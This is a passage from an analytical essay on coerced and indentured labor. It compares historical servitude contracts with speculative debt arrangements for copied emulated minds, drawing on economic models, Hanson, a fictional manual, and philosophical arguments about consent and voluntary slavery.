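The left side is the cost of one more unit of coercion, and the right side is the average saving on wages. Suppose C(g) is g²/20, so the next unit costs g/10. An employer whose worker succeeds half the time chooses 5 units of coercion, and one whose worker succeeds nine times out of ten chooses 9. Coercion also lowers what the employer pays for success, so the employer wants still more effort. Employers who demand harder work therefore use more coercion.

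The model predicts that workers with poor alternatives accept less pay, work harder and face more coercion than workers with good alternatives, even though the latter are more likely to leave. An employer has to pay workers with good alternatives more for each success, so he asks them for less effort and gains less from coercing them.

A worse outside option therefore hurts a worker both directly and by leading the employer to use more coercion. If the outside option falls from 20 to 15 and the employer responds by raising coercion from 5 to 7, the worker's welfare falls from 15 to 8. A coerced worker may still earn a lot in total by working very hard. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that workers are better off with less productive employers, because more productive ones use more coercion.

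Coercion by other employers matters too. A worker who runs away may end up with another employer who uses force. If the chance of this is γ each time, ũ is the value of free work and G is the average amount of coercion, the outside option is:

ū = ũ − [γ / (1 − γ)]G

If four out of five escapes end with another coercive employer, a worker who keeps running will meet four of them on average before finding free work. Each unit of coercion used by employers in general then lowers the value of leaving by four units. A worker may therefore be afraid to leave even an employer who uses little force.

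In this model, banning coercion always makes workers better off. The model leaves out how workers ended up with their employer and assumes that employers do not compete for workers. It therefore fits a worker already on a remote plantation better than a recruit comparing offers in London. We cannot use it to determine whether a recruit would have crossed the ocean if the lender could not enforce the contract.

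### Scarce labor can strengthen or weaken bondage

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar proposed that slavery and serfdom develop where land is plentiful and labor is scarce. Free peasants there can farm their own land, so landowners have to pay high wages and cannot charge much rent. Landowners can make more money by owning workers than by owning land. Domar's main example was Russia, where peasants moved to newly conquered land in the sixteenth century and the government gradually restricted their freedom to move.

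Other cases do not fit as well, including the jailing of English workers who quit. Serfdom declined in Western Europe even though the Black Death had made labor scarce there.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain this by separating two effects of scarce labor. With fewer workers, less gets produced and prices rise, so each worker's effort is worth more and employers use more coercion, as Domar expected. But scarce labor also raises free workers' wages, which gives unfree workers better alternatives and reduces coercion. Employers use more coercion overall if the value of a worker's output rises by more than the value of the worker's alternatives.

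For example, if a shortage of workers raises the value of a successful job by 10, coercion rises when the outside option improves by 4 and falls when it improves by 15. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that Western European serfs gained better alternatives after the Black Death, particularly in towns. Serfdom grew stronger in Eastern Europe after its population fell, where cities were fewer and weaker and Western buyers wanted the region's grain. They offer this as a plausible reading and do not measure the alternatives in either region.

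The rise in prosecutions of British workers when prices were high fits the first effect. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, used the same model to study 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. They found that landlords on balance used more coercion where there was more land per worker, although the effect weakened as land grew more plentiful. Because all the villages belonged to a single serf society, differences between political systems cannot explain the result, but the study also cannot show why some countries with scarce labor never had serfdom.

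### How unequal land leads to servile contracts

Landlords can also get cheap labor without forcing workers to sign contracts. Conning and Kevane describe an economy with 80 peasant households and two landlords, in which the landlords own 80 of the 100 units of land. If the landlords competed for tenants and workers, the economy would produce 100 units of output, of which the peasants would receive 62 from wages, rent and farming.

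But the landlords agree to divide the households between them and not to hire each other's peasants. Each landlord offers every household a plot in return for a fixed rent and some work on his own land. The tenants may not sublet the plot or hire anyone else to work on it without his consent.

A household that refuses can only farm its own small plot. If all the households did this, they would produce 47.4 units in total. The landlords can therefore set the rent so high that the peasants keep barely more than 47.4, and every household still agrees because the contract is slightly better than farming alone. Output remains at 100, but the landlords get almost 53 units instead of 38.

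Conning and Kevane argue that it is wrong to judge the contracts by comparing tenants with peasants farming their own plots, because the peasants would have earned much more if the landlords had competed. The comparison would make the contracts seem to have helped the tenants. The free-contract argument has the same flaw when it relies on the assumption that the peasants' poor alternatives were fixed.

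Force can come later. Tenants earn nothing for extra work on the landlord's land but keep what extra work on their own plots produces, so they have a reason to pretend to be sick or work slowly. Landlords also have a reason to hire away each other's tenants. They may then ask the government to punish tenants who break their contracts or leave.

The harm depends on how much land the peasants own. If the landlords in this example owned only half the land, the peasants would get, by the same formulas, about 75.5 units with competition and 71.6 with the tied contracts. The contracts would leave them about 4 units worse off instead of almost 15, because each household could produce more on its own land.

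If the government bans contracts that tie land to labor, peasants may not get the full 62 units. Landlords who own enough land can rent out less of it, which raises rents. Peasants with less land to farm need more paid work, which lowers wages. Total output falls because landlords farm too much land themselves, and peasants may earn only slightly more than under the tied contracts. Conning and Kevane find that a ban helps peasants least where they own little land, although this is where the contracts cost them most.

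Employers have also used the law to limit workers' alternatives after a ban. In December 1865, the month the United States abolished slavery, Louisiana's legislature passed a law requiring farm laborers to sign contracts by 10 January 1866 for the whole of that year. A laborer who left early would lose all wages still owed.

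## How an emulated mind could owe money for its own creation

A laborer in seventeenth-century London could not earn anything in Virginia until someone paid for his voyage. Similarly, a new copy of an emulated mind could not work until someone paid for a computer to run it. The copy would own nothing, so a lender could be repaid only from its future wages. In 1994, Hanson worked out what might happen if copies borrowed the money for the computers they run on.

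### The lawyer who agrees to a copy

Hanson imagines an emulated woman who practices contract law. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and a painting she owns, while the copy would start with only her training and memories.

He thinks she might plausibly agree if she decided that the copy would consider its life worth living. The copy could also work as a lawyer, so the question is largely financial. Its wages, plus interest on whatever it started with, would have to cover some minimum standard of living. If she expected wages well above that minimum, she could agree to a copy that started in debt. A lender would pay for the new brain and body, and the copy would repay the loan from its earnings. The lender could be the lawyer herself or anyone else, and might share more of the risk than usual,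 as in a joint investment.

The lawyer can probably predict what her copy would tolerate better than a parent can predict what a child would, because the copy starts with her mind. The copy's wages are harder to forecast, because other lawyers can accept similar offers and each new copy lowers the price of legal work.

Hanson supposes that an emulated lawyer weighs the company of other copies against the competition from them, and settles on the lowest income at which she would still agree to more copies. She then makes copies until wages fall to that level. Perhaps most emulated lawyers would reject this reasoning, but their refusal would not keep wages up. Suppose eight of ten emulated lawyers won't work for less than $50 an hour, and the other two would accept $5. Without copying, a firm that needs ten lawyers has to pay at least $50 to get them all. If the two can borrow to make copies,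 they can fill every job, and competition between them pushes the wage toward $5. The other eight lose their work, even though firms may employ more lawyers than before. The argument holds only if more than one lawyer is willing to work for the low wage, because a single one could limit her copies to keep her price up.

London merchants could not recruit this way, because a man willing to accept a ten-year term filled only one place on the ship, and the merchant still had to persuade others to fill the rest.

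Several things would slow the fall in wages. Early emulations might lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. New workers learn most jobs by watching other people do them, and a large family of identical minds might do badly in work that needs a variety of ideas. But wages could still fall in a trade that no emulation had trained for, because lenders could pay for copies to learn it if the wage covered the cost of learning.

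Hanson also expects lenders to look for and copy the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", meaning those who would accept very low pay and still value a hard life. He thinks these people would have the best chance of repaying. Each round of lending would produce more people like them. He adds that lenders could try to change a borrower's values with drugs or even torture, restarting the same mind until something worked. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects lenders wouldn't need to do it because people differ enough already.

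### Copy debt compared with an indenture

Copy debt has several features in common with an indenture, but a copy would carry some risks that an English servant did not.

| | English indenture | Copy debt |
|---|---|---|
| What the loan buys | A voyage, once | A computer that wears out |
| Who advances the money | A merchant | The original, an investor or a lending firm |
| Who can buy the claim | A planter | Anyone, if the law lets lenders sell the loan |
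| How the debtor repays | Labor for a fixed number of years | Wages, for as long as the debt lasts |
| If the work turns out to be worth less | The planter bears the loss | The copy owes just as much |
| What stops the debtor leaving | Courts add time for running away | The lender may control the hardware |
| What the debtor has at the end | Freedom dues | A paid-off computer, if it still works |

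Copies would all owe similar sums, as servants did, because the same hardware costs the same for any mind. The merchants in Galenson's records offered less productive servants longer terms, but a lender who could choose any mind would have little reason to do so. The differences in productivity that earned literate or skilled servants an earlier release would instead determine which minds were copied.

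A copy's debt could be smaller if the original gave it some money to start with. Kalm's *Servants in the Colonies*, from about 1750, reports that migrants who paid part of their passage served for a shorter time. It also describes old people who could not pay and sold their children, who then served for their parents' passage as well as their own. Similarly, if the lawyer had borrowed to learn her trade, her copies might each owe a share of that loan too. Hanson compares trained emulations to software, which companies sell for much more than it costs to copy, to recover the cost of developing it.

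The copy might have more freedom in its daily life than a servant. In his Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson describes a "debt" arrangement in which someone has to pay off a loan but can mostly choose their own job, location and living arrangements. This would be closer to a mortgage than to an indenture. The copy could look for better pay elsewhere if it could move to another computer or work for other employers from its current one.

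A servant's passage was a single expense, but a copy would have to keep replacing its hardware to go on working. Even after it had paid off the first computer, it might have to borrow for the next.

### What a copy would need to earn

Nobody can know what these computers would cost, but *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a story DataPacRat posted online in 2015 in the form of a user manual, gives detailed prices. DataPacRat set the prices by extending past trends in computing costs, so they are mutually consistent guesses rather than forecasts. LoadBear is a man whose brain a cryonics organization froze in 2028. By 2040, when the story takes place, anyone may download his emulated mind and run copies of it on certain conditions.

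The mind itself costs nothing. The memory to run it costs $20,000 and the processors cost $60, and this hardware loses a quarter of its value, or $5,015, each year. Electricity costs another $2,000 a year at human speed, so the copy has to earn $7,015 a year to cover its costs. With software that shortens sleep, it can work half the hours in a year, or 4,380 hours. It therefore has to earn about $1.60 an hour, which is the story's figure for the lowest rate at which a customer could rent a copy.

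The story gives no interest rate. At 10 percent, the rate in the earlier indenture example, a copy that had borrowed the full price would owe another $2,006 a year in interest and need to earn $2.06 an hour. The rate and the sums based on it are this author's, not DataPacRat's.

At $2.06 an hour, the copy can pay for power, replace worn hardware and pay the interest, but it never reduces the debt. If the price of hardware then halves, new copies borrow half as much and can work for $1.26 an hour, and the older copy has to accept the same wage to compete.

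| Each year | Original terms | New copy after the price falls | Older copy after the price falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt at the start | $20,060 | $10,030 | $20,060 |
| Pay | $9,021 | $5,511 | $5,511 |
| Power | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Replacing worn hardware | $5,015 | $2,508 | $2,508 |
| Left for the lender | $2,006 | $1,003 | $1,003 |
| Interest due | $2,006 | $1,003 | $2,006 |

The older copy's debt grows because the copy has only about $1,000 a year left to pay $2,006 in interest. Even if it never borrows again and wages fall no further, the debt doubles in about eleven and a half years. The copy could stop replacing its hardware and put that money toward the loan too. If the hardware lasted four years, the copy would then owe about $13,100, and borrowing $10,030 for another computer would leave it deeper in debt than when it started.

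LoadBear's prices fall much faster than this. By 2045, memory costs $2,371, processors $3.31 and power $220 a year. A new copy could then work for about $1,050 a year. An older copy that had paid only the interest on its 2040 loan would still owe almost twice that a year in interest alone.

The fall in prices need not lead the lender to evict the older copy. A new copy in the same machine could pay only $1,003 a year, which the older copy can already pay. The lender could halve the debt and lose nothing, but leaving it at $20,060 would preserve a claim on anything extra the copy ever earned. Estate owners in Yucatán had a similar reason to keep debts on their books.

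An indenture would protect the copy here because the planter would bear the loss. The joint investment that Hanson mentions would also protect it, if the lender agreed to accept whatever remained after the copy paid for power and hardware. The older copy would then pay $1,003 a year, and the shortfall would not be added to its debt.

At a slightly higher wage of $2.50 an hour and the original prices, the copy could clear its debt in about seven and a half years, not much longer than the term of some English servants. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects almost all wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities, once about a thousand people have been scanned. At four times $1.60, or $6.40 an hour, the copy would be free of debt in about a year. His estimate therefore allows for both a debt that is soon repaid and one that never is.

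Without the software that shortens sleep, LoadBear can work only 42 hours a week. The copy would then need to earn $4.13 an hour to cover its interest, and could not compete with copies that worked twice as long.

Running faster also lowers the cost per hour of work, because most of the cost is memory, which a fast copy uses more fully. A copy running at ten times human speed would need only $540 more for processors, plus ten times as much power, and could cover its costs and interest by earning about 62 cents for each hour of work it experienced. A copy that had to run at human speed to talk to biological clients would need to earn more than three times as much per hour. Hanson points out that interest would seem lower to fast minds, who could do years of work before a payment fell due. But if fast minds also built up wealth faster, market interest rates would rise for slower borrowers too.

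### Eviction and cheaper alternatives

Hanson expects some copies to fail, run out of money and be "evicted" from their brains and bodies. Many people would refuse to risk this because they regard it as death. Others would see it as losing only the experiences since the last copy was made, like forgetting a party after drinking too much. He expects the second group to accept more risks and so leave more copies.

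A critic in Singularity Weblog's *Robin Hanson Social Science or Extremist Politics in Disguise* compares deleting emulations that cannot pay for storage to shooting tenants who fail to pay rent. A landlord can evict a tenant without killing them, but a copy has nowhere else to exist.

Lenders could recover their hardware without deleting anybody. In LoadBear's world, storing a mind on a hard drive costs about $200, or 1 percent of the cost of the memory that runs it, so saving money is a weak reason to delete a copy over an unpaid debt. The manual recommends pausing and saving an unwanted copy, or giving it to somebody who will store it. But the saved copy couldn't wake up until someone paid for a computer to run it, and there might be nobody with a reason to do so.

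A copy could also run more slowly, which Overcoming Bias presents as a way for emulations to fall on hard times and stay free. Hanson assumes that the cost of hardware is roughly proportional to speed, in which case a copy at a tenth of human speed would need about a tenth of the money. But the slow copy would need almost as much memory as before, so at the story's prices its yearly costs and interest would fall by only a fifth while its hours of work fell by nine-tenths. Whether slowing down is a realistic alternative to servitude therefore depends on how much of the hardware's cost is memory.

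### Credit for a whole copy family

A lender might worry that copies would spend the loan and refuse to repay it. Hanson suggests that, if the law allowed it, lenders could discourage this by refusing to lend to an emulation if any other copy in its family had purposely defaulted, or by lending to the copy family as a whole.

The first method works like the sharing of defaulters' names in Genicot's model. It would be more effective against copies, because one copy's refusal to pay is good evidence of how the others would behave. It would also punish copies who had done nothing wrong. Lenders would have to tell refusal from bad luck, which is harder than Alabama's law implied in Lonzo Bailey's case.

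Lending to the whole family works as insurance. Suppose one copy in a family of fifty fails and owes $20,060. The other forty-nine could cover the debt for about $409 each. But at $2.06 an hour none would have anything to spare, so each would have to borrow more. If they were all contract lawyers, a fall in lawyers' wages would also hit all of them at once. Redemption by relatives was unreliable in a famine for the same reason, since the famine hit the relatives too.

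Hanson expects copy families to become units of finance and liability, partly because their members would trust one another more than identical twins do today. To share liability, each family would need to control who could copy its members. LoadBear refuses to share debts because he has given his mind away, so anyone could start a copy, run up debts and leave the other copies to pay them.

### Who would receive the repayments

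Hanson claims that copy debt could make most biological people richer, even as their wages fell. They would own shares in firms that lent to emulations, and interest from the copies would replace their pay, so they could stop working and still grow richer. This would happen only if a large enough share of emulations' wages went to repaying loans and people owned a broad mix of assets.

In the story, a copy earns $2.06 an hour and pays about 78 percent of its wages for hardware and interest. Most of that replaces worn hardware, and the lender earns $2,006 a year in interest on each copy's loan. A biological lawyer who lost a salary of $60,000 would need the interest on about thirty such loans to replace it, an investment of roughly $600,000. Many people own far less than this, and those who live by their wages would lose the most.

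Hanson recognizes the problem and suggests that people could exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds before emulations arrived. They would be selling claims on their own future labor, and buyers who also expected wages to fall would not pay much for those claims. If people failed to prepare, he would prefer that governments tax emulations and copies rather than ban them, and give the money to those who had lost out. He notes that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

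People living on copies' repayments would also have a reason to vote for strict debt laws, much as Southern planters gained from the enticement laws. Hanson compares emulations refusing to repay to children refusing to repay their student loans. He thinks revolt is rare among people who live and work together, and warns that treating emulations as property would be especially unwise.

### LoadBear's terms and who could enforce them

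LoadBear's conditions for running a copy of him make a useful model contract. The debt for creating the copy must not be unreasonable, and the copy must go free if it has no reasonable chance of paying it off. It must be able to contact outsiders, and nobody may torture it. An owner who pauses a copy should at least stop charging interest until it runs again.

The limit on debt is the easiest to check, at least for hardware, because anyone can look up the price of memory. Charges for software, training or extra speed would be harder to judge. The copies in the story could use their own network to compare what different owners charged. But the contract sets no maximum, so a court or arbitrator would have to decide what was unreasonable.

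The promise of a fair chance to repay would be hard to keep when hardware got cheaper. A debt of $20,060 might be reasonable when the copy started and impossible to repay a year later, and the contract does not specify which date matters. Release would also help only if the copy had hardware to run on. A guide for freed copies, which LoadBear quotes in the notes to the story, advises them first to earn about $200 for a backup and to charge at least $2 an hour. If they rented hardware for about $7,000 a year, this would leave them about $1,760. If the owner is an emulation who can no longer pay to run both of them, the contract strictly requires the owner to free the copy, but LoadBear does not expect the owner to die to honor it.

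Outside contact makes the other conditions enforceable, much as a consul might have helped the Chinese workers in Cuba. The owner must give the copy an uncensored line to at least one body on a list that includes several Canadian governments, a cryonics society and the copies' own network. At the time of the story, 2,387 copies are running. Another 182 have missed their scheduled check-ins, and the network presumes or has confirmed that their owners paused or deleted them. So the network can notice when a copy goes silent, but it may be unable to find or free it.

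The torture of an emulated mind would be particularly hard to prove because, as Hanson notes, it could leave no physical evidence. One copy in the story loses its connection and works alone for thirty years of its own time. When it finds a way around the limits on its software, the computer running it detects this and shuts it down.

A copy cannot notice that its owner has paused it or object to the charges. At 10 percent interest, a copy paused for a little over seven years would wake up owing twice as much. The manual calls it "poor form" to keep charging a paused copy for computing it has already used, which sounds more like etiquette than law. To enforce the rule, an outsider would have to record when the copy stopped and started. Even freed copies have to pay rent on their hardware while paused.

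LoadBear relies mainly on refusing to work. If an owner breaks the terms, the copy considers itself free and tries to move to another computer. The threat to stop working would be most effective against an owner who had spent months training the copy. An owner with an untrained copy could delete it and start a fresh one that knew nothing of the dispute. DataPacRat's notes mention that someone could secretly run copies again and again to find out how to manipulate them.

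Each condition would be stronger if the copy could sue. In the notes' fictional America, emulations can own property and bring lawsuits, as corporations can, but cannot vote. Many other countries in the story have no laws about them. No real legal system has had to deal with an emulated person. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib says AI systems now belong to the people who own or make them. He proposes giving sufficiently capable ones a small set of private-law rights.

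If courts treated an emulation as ordinary software, its owner would not need a debt to force it to work. LoadBear partly anticipates this, because his terms can also serve as a software license. An owner who broke them might be infringing the copyright in LoadBear's mind, but the copy would depend on the copyright holder to find out and sue.

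## Whether a person can agree to servitude on behalf of a copy

If a copy could go to court to escape its contract, the lender would produce the agreement that the original signed before the copy existed, and might add that the copy remembers signing it. The court would have to decide whether people can sell their own freedom at all, and whether they can also sell a copy's.

### Selling one's own freedom

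The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought others should usually let adults make their own choices, but he made an exception for selling oneself into slavery. In a passage that Spicksley quotes, he explains that we leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty. Someone who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty, so respect for liberty is no reason to uphold the sale. Mill also thought any binding agreement between people should include a way out, or at least a time limit.

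Mill's argument does not apply to servitude for a limited time. A London laborer who signed for five years gave up some freedom for better prospects later. The philosopher Stephen Kershnar uses indentures to defend slavery contracts, because we already accept agreements that resemble temporary slavery. But unlike an indentured servant, a person bound for life can never leave, and so can't correct a mistake. Mill's argument therefore counts against a loan that the borrower can never repay, even if the contract does not mention slavery.

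Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, objected that a master with the right to use someone's powers as he pleased could exhaust them until the person died or despaired, as planters on the sugar islands did to their slaves. Kant also held that we must never treat a person merely as a means to our own ends.

One reply is that a contract can limit the master's power. The seventeenth-century jurists Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf thought that even complete slavery gave a master only a right to lifelong service, and no right to kill. John Locke, who rejected slavery by agreement, still accepted that people could sell themselves into "drudgery". Blackstone compared lifelong service to a long apprenticeship. But a master with a right only to someone's work can still work them to death if nobody checks on him.

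Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill and Kant. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he wrote that he believed a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. This view fits his test for voluntary agreements, a test that Basu disputes. Nozick imagined a society in which most people sold only some of the rights over themselves, and few became complete slaves.

There is also an economic argument for allowing such sales. Ellerman's *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery* quotes the economist Frank Knight, who complained that workers could not raise money on their future earnings because courts would not enforce a promise of future labor. Colonial courts did enforce such promises, so merchants were willing to pay for poor migrants' voyages.

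Murray Rothbard, a libertarian like Nozick, thought voluntary slavery was a contradiction. A laborer who obeys willingly is not yet a slave, and if he changes his mind and the master forces him to stay, his service is no longer voluntary. The Indiana court that freed Mary Clark reasoned similarly. Nozick could have replied that every binding contract holds people to choices they may regret. But courts can usually make up for a broken promise with money, while a master can enforce slavery only by using force against the slave. Ellerman cites a report that Nozick later accepted that people should not be able to give up certain rights.

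Ellerman argues that a contract to sell oneself is void, however genuine the consent, because to uphold it the law would have to treat a person as a thing. When someone hands over a tool, the new holder decides how to use it and is responsible for the results. People can't hand themselves over in this way. A hired criminal who follows orders still decides to obey, and a court will convict him along with his employer. A person who has sold himself also still decides to obey. American slave law openly treated people as things. One judge before the Civil War wrote that slaves were persons when they committed crimes and things in civil matters.

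Ellerman's argument may rule out too much, because employees can't hand over responsibility for their actions either. Employers only want them to follow instructions, and a buyer of lifelong service could say they want only that too. A 1982 article published under the name J. Philmore claims that any decisive argument against voluntary slavery would also apply to ordinary employment. Ellerman could avoid this problem by objecting only to contracts that take away a person's legal standing. But his argument would then not cover a debtor who can own property and sue, and an emulation could owe a copy debt while keeping those rights.

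### The abolitionists' definition

Some people would end the argument by saying that a slave, by definition, has not agreed to anything. Spicksley shows how abolitionists came to use the word this way. Thomas Clarkson's 1786 essay against the slave trade began by dividing slavery into voluntary and involuntary kinds. He then argued that people who had sold themselves because they were poor were more like servants, since they had a contract and could usually demand their release if a master mistreated them. He reserved "proper slave" for people seized by force. Another abolitionist, Granville Sharp, accepted that a master could claim someone's lifelong service if he had an authentic written contract.

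This distinction suited a campaign against a trade in captives who had plainly agreed to nothing. But if courts adopted it, a lender could use the original's signature to show that a copy was a servant, whatever the copy's living conditions.

### Who agrees when the worker is a copy

Suppose the emulated lawyer agrees to let a lender run a copy of her, which will work to pay for the computer it runs on. Her agreement could lead to four quite different arrangements.

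| Arrangement | Who agreed | Who does the work | Who could refuse, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender copies her the same day | The lawyer, and the copy remembers agreeing | The copy | The lawyer before copying, the copy only after waking |
| The lender runs a stored scan years later | The lawyer as she was when scanned | Every copy run from the scan | Each copy after waking, but the lender can start again |
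| The lender edits the copy, or chooses someone who is already willing | The lawyer before editing, or the willing person | The willing copies | An edited copy may be unable to want to refuse |
| The copy makes more copies, which share its debt | The indebted copy | The new copies as well | The new copies, once they already owe the money |

In all four, refusing could lead to pausing or deletion, because the copy needs a computer that the lender may control.

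### When the copy remembers signing

The lawyer signs the contract on Monday, and a technician copies her that night. On Tuesday, she and her copy both remember signing, but the copy starts work owing $20,060 while the lawyer goes home to her spouse.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity, such as links of memory and intention, matters in survival, rather than being strictly the same person. By that standard, the copy continues the life of the woman who signed just as much as the mind at home does. Philosophers disagree about this. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers surveyed thought or leaned toward thinking that the person would survive, and slightly fewer that the person would die.

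If Parfit is right, the copy can't simply say that someone else signed. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that related copies may share responsibilities, just as we hold people responsible for what they did when they were younger. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, goes further, arguing that if copies of the same person enslave one another, the victims can be in that position only because they are the kind of people who would do the same.

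But someone who signs an ordinary contract usually gets both its benefits and its burdens, whereas here one mind gets the benefits and the other does the work. Suppose the lender's payment is worth 30 points to the lawyer at home, and working off the debt leaves the copy 50 points worse off. If the lawyer, before she is copied, thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either, she expects to lose 10 points and refuses. If she is sure she will wake up at home, she expects to gain 30 and signs.

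If the contract allows ten copies, the average loss across all eleven minds is about 43 points, but the second kind of signer still gains 30. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 18* expects that some people would agree to be copied with almost no promises about how the copy would live, because they would not identify with it. These people would be the easiest for lenders to recruit, but their consent would be the weakest evidence that the arrangement was good for the copy.

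The lawyer could have refused on Monday and lost only the payment, but if the copy refuses, it risks losing the computer it runs on. The Württemberg migrants who refused to sign in 1819 had at least already landed in Philadelphia and could look for work there. If the copy keeps working, a court can't tell whether it accepts the terms or fears deletion.

### When someone runs an old scan

The lender could store the scan and run it fifteen years later. The copy would feel as though it had signed yesterday, even though wages, hardware prices and the law had changed. The lender would know about these changes, but the copy would learn only what the lender let it find out. It would be in a worse position than an Indian indentured recruit, who might at least have talked to someone back from the colonies.

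Suppose a lawyer is scanned at thirty-five and signs a contract committing her copy to work for a lender. At fifty she might regret signing and ask the lender to destroy the scan, while the copy, waking with her mind as it was at thirty-five, still wants the work. If they are the same person, her latest decision should count. If they are different people, she can't have agreed on the copy's behalf, and the lender has to ask the copy. So her original signature isn't enough on either view.

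One scan could also produce many workers. Shulman expects businesses to look for the moment when an emulation is most productive, save it in that state, and run a new copy for each short task, deleting each copy afterward to free its computer for the next. This might multiply output severalfold for tasks under an hour. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that finds its emulation does paperwork best when she believes she has just returned from a pleasant vacation. Each copy would remember agreeing to a job but would not know how many other copies had already done it.

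A lender could also get around a refusal by running the scan again and describing the job differently. If 99 copies refused and the hundredth agreed, the lender could delete the 99 and show the court a willing worker. The court would need a record of every attempt. The court could also apply Mill's idea of a time limit by making the lawyer's consent expire, so the lender had to ask again each time it ran the scan, with an outsider present to explain what had changed.

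### Choosing or making a willing worker

At least six states, including Louisiana in 1859, passed laws before the Civil War that let free Black people choose a master and become slaves. The historian Emily West found that slaveholders had tricked or persuaded desperate people into asking for enslavement. Even so, fewer than 200 people applied, from a free Black population of just over 250,000. Southern newspapers presented the petitions as proof that slavery was better than freedom.

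Fewer than one in a thousand people applied, far too few to supply the South with workers. If people could be copied, one applicant would be enough. If 999 of 1,000 scanned people refused a contract and one accepted, a lender could make a million copies of that person. Every worker would then have agreed to the contract, even though almost everyone offered it had refused.

Bostrom discusses this possibility in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, under "Voluntary slavery, casual death". According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, he thinks that artificial minds might live much like slaves without legally being slaves, and that selection might favor those who liked it. Making a copy and then switching it off would often be convenient. He does not think it obvious that emulations would enjoy working all the time.

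Shulman explains why some families of copies would accept deletion. Some people might regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening, as Hanson suggests. Others might accept it as soldiers accept the risk of death, provided another copy took over their projects. A business could strengthen these attitudes by testing different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keeping the ones that responded best. Shulman expects such families to be more productive than emulations that care about their own survival, and so able to outbid them for computers.

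A person who is copied might also want to make her copies more self-sacrificing. If she cares equally about two future copies, she would usually prefer that they care equally about each other, even if she has no such concern for copies of herself that already exist.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 18* disagree about whether badly paid emulations would be like slaves. One argues that most people in history were poor without living like slaves, and that emulations would not have to suffer hunger, cold or illness. The post quotes Hanson, who advises people to learn what such workers enjoy and take pride in before rejecting their way of life.

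His advice is reasonable if the copies can say what they think without risking deletion. But lenders would have chosen them for accepting low pay, and a copy that accepts low pay may not live well. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a mind capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. They also argue that consent does not reliably protect such minds, because one unusually compliant person could copy themselves into a large exploited underclass. They add that nobody should make a mind that would probably have a wretched life, even if it would later say it was glad to exist.

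Editing is more serious than selection, because it changes what a mind wants. Bradley and Saad use the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds from thousands of volunteers' brain scans, to show why consent can't justify editing. The company deceives her, erases her memories and alters her until she reliably wants what it wants. Bradley and Saad describe ten ways this could wrong her, including destroying copies, causing suffering and exploiting her work.

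The company could end up with an Emma who said she consented, but Bradley and Saad point out that she could not have consented to the process that made her say it. Her consent would not be informed, because the company would have deceived her. She would also keep changing, so her consent at one stage would not guarantee her consent later.

Unlike Emma, the lawyer was a particular person, so a lender could ask her permission before the edit to make her copy more obedient. Her agreement would carry some weight, but the edited copy's later enthusiasm would add nothing, because the lender would have produced it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind approve or veto changes after seeing their effects. This safeguard would work only if someone independent of the lender ran the saved version, because a lender could otherwise keep rerunning it until it approved.

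### Designed AI and copied people

Philosophers have also debated whether people may create AI systems that want to serve them. Petersen argues in *The ethics of robot servitude* that designing such robots could be permissible. Bales (2024) argues against it in *Against Willing Servitude*, where he considers AI systems that matter morally, are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy serving, could leave at any time, and want nothing unrelated to their service.

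Bales argues that making such a system would impair its autonomy, or ability to govern itself. It would clean a room only because a person wanted it clean, and all its other goals would also depend on somebody else's wishes. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who devotes herself entirely to what her husband wants. He also objects that the makers would have chosen the system's desires to suit themselves.

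Bales limits his conclusion to systems that desire to serve from the start and sets aside cases where someone overwrites earlier desires, so his argument does not directly cover copied people. A person a lender selects has hobbies, friendships and opinions that nobody designed, so not all her wishes depend on someone else's.

One of his supporting examples, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, fits an edited copy much better. Ann works hard at her studies, while Beth has other interests. A dean has Beth hypnotized, and she becomes just as hardworking as Ann. Their minds are now alike in the relevant ways, but only Ann seems to govern herself, because the dean replaced Beth's values with ones he chose. A lender who edited the lawyer's copy would be doing to it what the dean did to Beth.

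### When copies inherit a debt

A copy in debt could make more copies and divide the debt among them. In LoadBear's world, a copy earning $2.50 an hour has $3,935 a year left after paying for power and replacing worn hardware. At 10 percent interest, it can clear a debt of $20,060 in about seven and a half years. It could also make two more copies, each of which borrows $20,060 for its own computer, and split the old debt equally among all three.

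| | Debt after sharing | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| The copy that agreed to share the debt | $6,687 | About 2 years |
| Each new copy | $26,747 | About 12 years |

If each copy owed only for its own computer, all three would need about seven and a half years. Sharing the debt lets the one that made the decision go free early but makes the others serve longer. If it thought it was equally likely to wake up as any of the three, it would expect to serve about eight and a half years on average, and so would have a reason not to share the debt. A lender who expected all three to repay in full would have no reason to object.

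Pufendorf argued that such obligations could pass to a slave's child. As Ellerman quotes him, the child ate the master's food long before it could be of any use, and a lifetime of service could hardly be worth much more than its keep, so it could not leave without the master's permission. The same argument would apply to a copy, which needs a computer from the moment it wakes. But the copy in the example can pay for its computer in seven and a half years, so the cost of creating it can't justify holding it for longer or making it pay for somebody else's computer.

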